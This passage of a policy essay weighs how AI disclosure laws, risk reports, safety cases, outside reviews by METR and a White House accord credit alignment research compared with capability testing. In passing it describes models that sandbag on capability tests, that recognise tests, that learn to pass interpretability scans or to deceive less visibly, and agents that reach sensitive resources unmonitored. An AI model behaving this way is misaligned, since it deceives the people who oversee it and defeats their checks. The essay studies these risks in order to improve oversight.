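|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | Reported work grows after the laws, and unreported work falls because of it | No documented case of this so far |
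| Technical readiness | Methods gain staff and space in reports once they start to work | Interpretability teams dropped a disappointing method and adopted newer tools |
| Commercial use | Long-term research of every kind loses to work that improves products | Employees describe this at OpenAI, and Chen denies it |
| Stronger models | Testing, monitoring, security and alignment work all grow together | Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded safety work in 2026 |
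| Earlier voluntary pledges | Companies keep doing what they had already promised, with no break in 2026 | Capability thresholds date from 2023 |

The stronger-models explanation has the most direct support, because companies have offered it themselves. When OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, it said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks while it secured its research environments and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. A company's account of its own motives deserves some suspicion, but OpenAI gave up valuable training time, which it didn't need to do to produce a good report.

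Outsiders could check this explanation against the disclosure argument. If testing is growing because models are stronger, alignment research should grow too, since both become more urgent. The disclosure argument predicts that alignment research will stall or shrink while testing grows. Anthropic's staff moves fit the first pattern, though they would be better evidence if the company said how many people went to each area.

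Companies often write voluntary pledges and legal duties into similar documents, which makes them harder to tell apart. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, a program that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It called this a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it had run between April and September.

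SB 53 was in force by then, but it did not require this goal. Anthropic made a piece of research reportable by choosing a comparison in advance, which worked because the company could count and assess the jailbreaks people found. Doing the same for research into how models acquire goals would be much harder. A company that likes to announce finished goals will therefore tend to choose projects with a clear finish, even if no law applies to it. That would be legibility bias in the broad sense, caused by the company's own promises.

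The causes can also work together. More capable models led to incidents, which increased both the demand for public explanations and the practical value of interpretability. Commercial success then let Anthropic fund more of everything. Assigning each cause a percentage of the change would mostly be guesswork.

Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. OpenAI's researchers have to apply for computing power, so executives have presumably approved some alignment projects and rejected others, both before and after January 2026. If rejections rose after the law took effect, and the computing power went to tests for the next transparency report, that would be displacement. The law would have little to do with the rise if the computing power went to ChatGPT instead. Neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer has published records of these decisions.

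## Reporting rules that could credit hard-to-report work

A disclosure rule can keep testing from displacing research even if it rewards research less than testing. In the worked example above, disclosure added a reward *r* for each unit of reportable work. Suppose a different rule also adds a reward *s* for each unit of hard-to-report work. The amount of hard-to-report work then changes by (s − g·r)/(1 − g²), so it doesn't fall as long as *s* is at least g·r. If g = 0.5, research needs only half as much extra credit as testing to avoid a decline. If a company can't expand its safety staff, research needs as much extra credit as testing.

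People have proposed several ways to credit hard-to-report work, from naming interpretability in the law to placing an outside reviewer inside the company, but each also gives companies a new way to look better than they are.

### Naming the method

In April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, Amodei suggested in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a transparency law should make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which ones were acting more responsibly. He didn't want governments to require interpretability audits yet, because the techniques were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require. Anthropic (2023) had already asked the US government to make companies disclose their evaluation methods and results,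 though not always in public.

Under SB 53 as it passed, a company can leave interpretability out of its framework without anyone noticing. If the law included a question about it, a company with no program would have to admit that or leave an obvious blank. Customers, recruits and the organizations that grade AI companies could compare the answers, so companies would get some public credit for this research even without a score.

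Those readers would have trouble telling a good audit from a bad one, though. A company could examine one early version of a model with a weak method and describe the work in three pages. A more useful rule would also require companies to report how often their method finds goals that researchers have planted, and whether they used the audit's results in training. Amodei hopes developers will be able to use a kind of brain scan as doctors do, to find a problem in a model, treat it and scan again. But if a company treats the problem by training the model until the scan looks clean, it may only have taught the model to pass the scan.

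Reporting rules that name a method too precisely can also keep people working on it for too long. Much of Amodei's optimism came from research that matched combinations of artificial neurons to concepts. Anthropic had found more than 30 million of these combinations, called features, in one medium-sized model, although Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. A law that required a count of features would have produced an impressive number, but it would also have encouraged companies to continue with an approach that leading teams have since given lower priority. Amodei's broader question would have remained relevant after that change.

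Even the broad question helps only interpretability research. The document would still have no place for a year of research into how models pick up unintended goals, and that research would have to compete with one more kind of work that can be reported.

### Safety cases and risk reports

A law could instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe. The company starts with a claim, such as that its model won't cause a catastrophic cyberattack, and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. It could argue that the model lacks the skill to carry out an attack, that safeguards would stop one, or that the model wouldn't attempt one. A low score on hacking tasks supports the first claim only if the model didn't deliberately underperform, and an interpretability audit may be the best evidence that it didn't. A company would therefore get credit for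 alignment research wherever its argument would fail without it. That credit should grow as models improve, because a company whose model clearly has the skill must rely on the other claims.

The readers have to be experts who can find the weak step. They also have to allow for the writer being an advocate, which is the main reason Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, prefers a different document. His *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that companies publish all the significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk, including misbehavior by models, security incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews, and any risk the company can't rule out for lack of evidence. The report wouldn't have to state how high the risk is.

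Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case distorts researchers' thinking. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so, and the company will want the case to be as flattering as possible. He also expects that a company without a good case would go ahead anyway, so writing one would bias researchers without stopping the company. Companies could still play down bad news in a risk report, but he thinks it helps to ask researchers for the strongest evidence on both sides.

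This difference matters a lot for hard-to-report work. Discovering a new way for models to deceive their developers makes a safety case harder to write, but readers of a risk report would want to know about it.

The best argument against Greenblatt's proposal concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about misalignment will probably be sparse, and companies can hide unfavorable evidence or avoid looking for it. If developers have to prove safety, sparse evidence means they have failed, which seems like a reason to pause, but if critics have to prove danger, it seems like permission to continue.

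Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden but doubts that requiring safety cases would achieve this. He expects companies to write bad ones and doesn't think pointing out their flaws would be enough to trigger strong action. As a compromise, a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for reviewers to criticize, and should announce when it can no longer make a convincing one.

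The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can stop a release. Under SB 53, no official can block a model on the grounds that the argument for its safety is weak, so putting the burden of proof on developers would change little in California, and the fuller collection of evidence seems more useful. But Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that governments should have this power. Outsiders would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Officials would then need a rule for unclear cases, which would make the argument for putting the burden on developers much stronger. A bad test result would also hurt a company far more than it does now, giving companies more reason to prepare narrowly for the tests, as Chicago's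 schools did.

### Anthropic's risk reports as a trial

None of the state disclosure laws requires a risk report, but Anthropic has published several. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company expected under its own scaling policy. They concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

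Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, resembles Greenblatt's compromise. The section on misalignment is an argument made up of eight claims, which is a safety case in all but name, and it ends with limitations and an outlook. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic discloses mistakes. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several of them:

- Anthropic exposed models' chain of thought to grading pressure.
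- It trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run.
- In one instance, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

No capability score would have revealed any of these. Only alignment researchers would think to report the grading mistake, for example. If graders reward some kinds of written reasoning, a model may learn to produce those kinds, and people who monitor its reasoning will learn less from it.

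The argument can also draw on research that a transparency report leaves out. One of the eight claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to be present without Anthropic knowing about it. Anthropic supports this with its experience with earlier models and adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. A long project on how models acquire goals could strengthen the points about training even if it never produced a figure for any particular model.

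An argument like this can look stronger than it is when several pieces of evidence share a weakness. In an invented example, a reader starts with a 10% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, then learns of three findings that are each twice as likely if the model doesn't have it. If the findings are independent, the chance falls to about 1.4%. But if all three would be wrong for the same reason, perhaps because the model recognizes tests, they provide no more evidence than one finding, and the chance is about 5.3%. A company could therefore gain by adding supporting claims that contain little new information.

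METR examined the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

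So even in a document with plenty of space for alignment evidence, the evidence about capabilities mattered most. Legibility bias is a poor explanation for this, because the reviewers were specialists who had read the full internal report and didn't need a convenient score. They seem to have found the alignment evidence weaker, which fits the alternative explanation that some methods aren't reliable yet. The result should still encourage Anthropic to invest in alignment research. Its models are becoming more capable, so it can't rely on their limits for long, and outside reviewers have now said publicly that the rest of its argument isn't good enough.

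Anthropic withheld some examples from the published version, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without the examples, even careful public readers could not have reached the same view and could have been too reassured.

Risk reports also take time from the people whose work they are supposed to credit. The pilot, which Anthropic published on its alignment research blog, had four authors and two internal reviewers. If six researchers each spent a month on every report, three reports a year would take 18 months of work, or one and a half full-time researchers. A team of 70 could manage that easily, but a team of five would lose 30% of its time.

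### Reports that only officials read

Companies may be more candid with officials than with the public, which is an argument for confidential documents like California's internal-use summaries and the European Model Report. In the Model Report, companies must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the limitations of its mitigations.

Both European requirements suit alignment work. To justify a risk, a company has to explain why its scores make the risk acceptable, not just list them. When discussing limitations, a company that had trained a model not to deceive people could admit that it might have taught the model to deceive them less visibly. It would probably be reluctant to write this in a public document, especially after California sued OpenAI and cited OpenAI's own findings in the lawsuit.

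However, only officials can reward the company for this work, so the public reward for testing would stay as large as before. The officials may also have little time. The EU's AI Office is short of staff, and California's summaries go to an agency that mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Officials in a hurry may well turn first to a long report's table of results.

Officials may also have few promises to check California's summaries against. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A flexible framework can leave room for better research methods, but it also makes it harder for officials to notice when a company has done less than it should.

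The standards can be secret as well as the reports. In August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported that the US government was keeping its framework for evaluating AI models private and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that had reviewed the framework with the White House. The following month, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged the president to release it. If only officials and a few large companies know what counts as good evidence, other developers can't tell whether they would get any credit for alignment research.

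### Reviewers with access

An outside reviewer can read the confidential evidence and publish an assessment of it. METR has done this for Anthropic since the pilot report, with different amounts of access each time. In the relatively lightweight October review, METR saw only the internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it removed nothing.

METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Alongside that assessment, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed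 Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Earlier in the year, METR had judged that the matching section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the claim of very low risk (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

These reviews give credit in a way a table of scores can't, because METR can accept a conclusion and still reject the reasoning behind it. A reviewer can also ask for what is missing. For METR's March 2026 review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also gave METR a revised report about three weeks after the original, and METR (2026) expected matching changes to the public text.

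METR has also tried separating reviews from product launches. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that covered misalignment risks from AI agents working inside the companies (*METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at release. They would also suit slow research better, because a study that takes 18 months can't be ready for every launch but can inform the next company-wide review after it is finished.

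Reviewers depend on the companies they review, though. According to Scripps News, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but companies give it access and free use of their models. A company can decline further reviews after one it dislikes, or avoid the publicity of a bad review by never inviting reviewers. Voluntary reviews could therefore put the more open companies at a disadvantage.

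Redactions are another problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the company had redacted a lot from METR's November work and that this made it harder for others to check (*ETV Bharat's Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

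Greenblatt would go further by having companies follow a published redaction policy and having reviewers with no financial ties to them comment on whether the redactions hid key evidence. Ideally, he would have outsiders write the risk report while working inside the company with the same access as employees. He recognizes that staff might share less information with each other if they thought an outsider would publish it.

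Because all this is expensive, Greenblatt is sympathetic to requiring the full version only once AI substantially speeds up AI research, for example by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help was much of the reason. The measures differ, but Anthropic has probably come close to Greenblatt's threshold and may have passed it.

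### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) and promised to hire outside auditors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

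The companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it morally binding.

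Unlike the state laws, the accord mentions alignment by name. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House wants controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models don't access systems in unexpected ways. A company could use interpretability tools for this, and an auditor would then have a reason to examine how well the tools work.

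Research into why models try to break into systems would gain less, because the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended. A company with a modest control that always works could get a cleaner audit than one with an ambitious control that sometimes fails. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They may choose demanding standards, since several of them have had embarrassing incidents, but they also have reason to choose ones they can already meet.

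Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for mandatory outside checks. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal included independent audits and government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that mandatory reviews would favor large, well-funded companies. A small developer might have to pay for an audit with money it would have spent on research, and better reporting rules are supposed to prevent that kind of displacement.

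### Publishing what safety work costs

A law could also require companies to publish how many staff and how much money and computing power they devote to each kind of safety work. Investors, researchers and officials could use the figures. A company would then get credit for a research project before it produced results, and even if it failed. Outsiders would also have the records they need to test for displacement.

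The obvious weakness of reporting spending by category is that companies can relabel other work as safety research. Suppose a company spends $60 million on alignment and another $60 million on stopping its coding assistant from making mistakes. If it counts the coding work as alignment research, on the grounds that users intend their code to work, its reported alignment spending doubles to $120 million without any additional research.

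The company might not be lying, because training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also makes it a better product. Any rule for splitting the cost between the two purposes will be somewhat arbitrary. Computing power is hard to divide for the same reason. OpenAI's figure of about 20% for monitoring overhead is fairly clear because it measures what monitoring adds, but a training run that serves both safety and sales has no natural dividing line.

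Stable definitions would help readers tell real growth from relabeling. A company that changed what it counted as alignment research could be required to recalculate earlier years under the new definition. An auditor could also check what a sample of projects was for. The categories should separate evaluations from alignment and interpretability, since a single total for "safety" would hide whether evaluations were displacing the other two. But they shouldn't be so narrow that competitors could infer which method a company is prioritizing.

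Spending figures would also favor expensive work. A team that found a cheap way to detect deception would look worse than one that spent ten times as much and found nothing, so spending is more useful as a check on other reports than as a target.

### Removing the bias or moving it

Naming interpretability in the law would mostly shift the bias toward the kinds of research that lawmakers thought to mention. Companies would gain from doing that research, and other research would be no better off. Under confidential reporting, officials read the reports, and they can remove the bias only if they have the time and expertise to judge an argument. The White House accord gives that role to auditors and company directors, and its effect will depend on standards that the companies have yet to write.

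Risk reports with expert reviewers come closest to removing the bias, because reviewers can give a long argument the weight it deserves. Their conclusions won't always favor alignment research, as METR's October review shows, but a fair reader shouldn't reward weak evidence just because it was hard to produce. Some bias can return when the public hears the result. In a heading summarizing that review, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk is low. The heading is accurate, but "risk is low" is as short and easy to repeat as any test score, and many people will remember only that part.

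Even a good risk report can miss research that has not yet produced results. Only spending disclosure would credit that work directly, but companies could easily inflate the figures. Reviewers who already have access to a company's internal records would be best placed to catch this, so combining spending disclosure with such reviews would probably work better than either alone.
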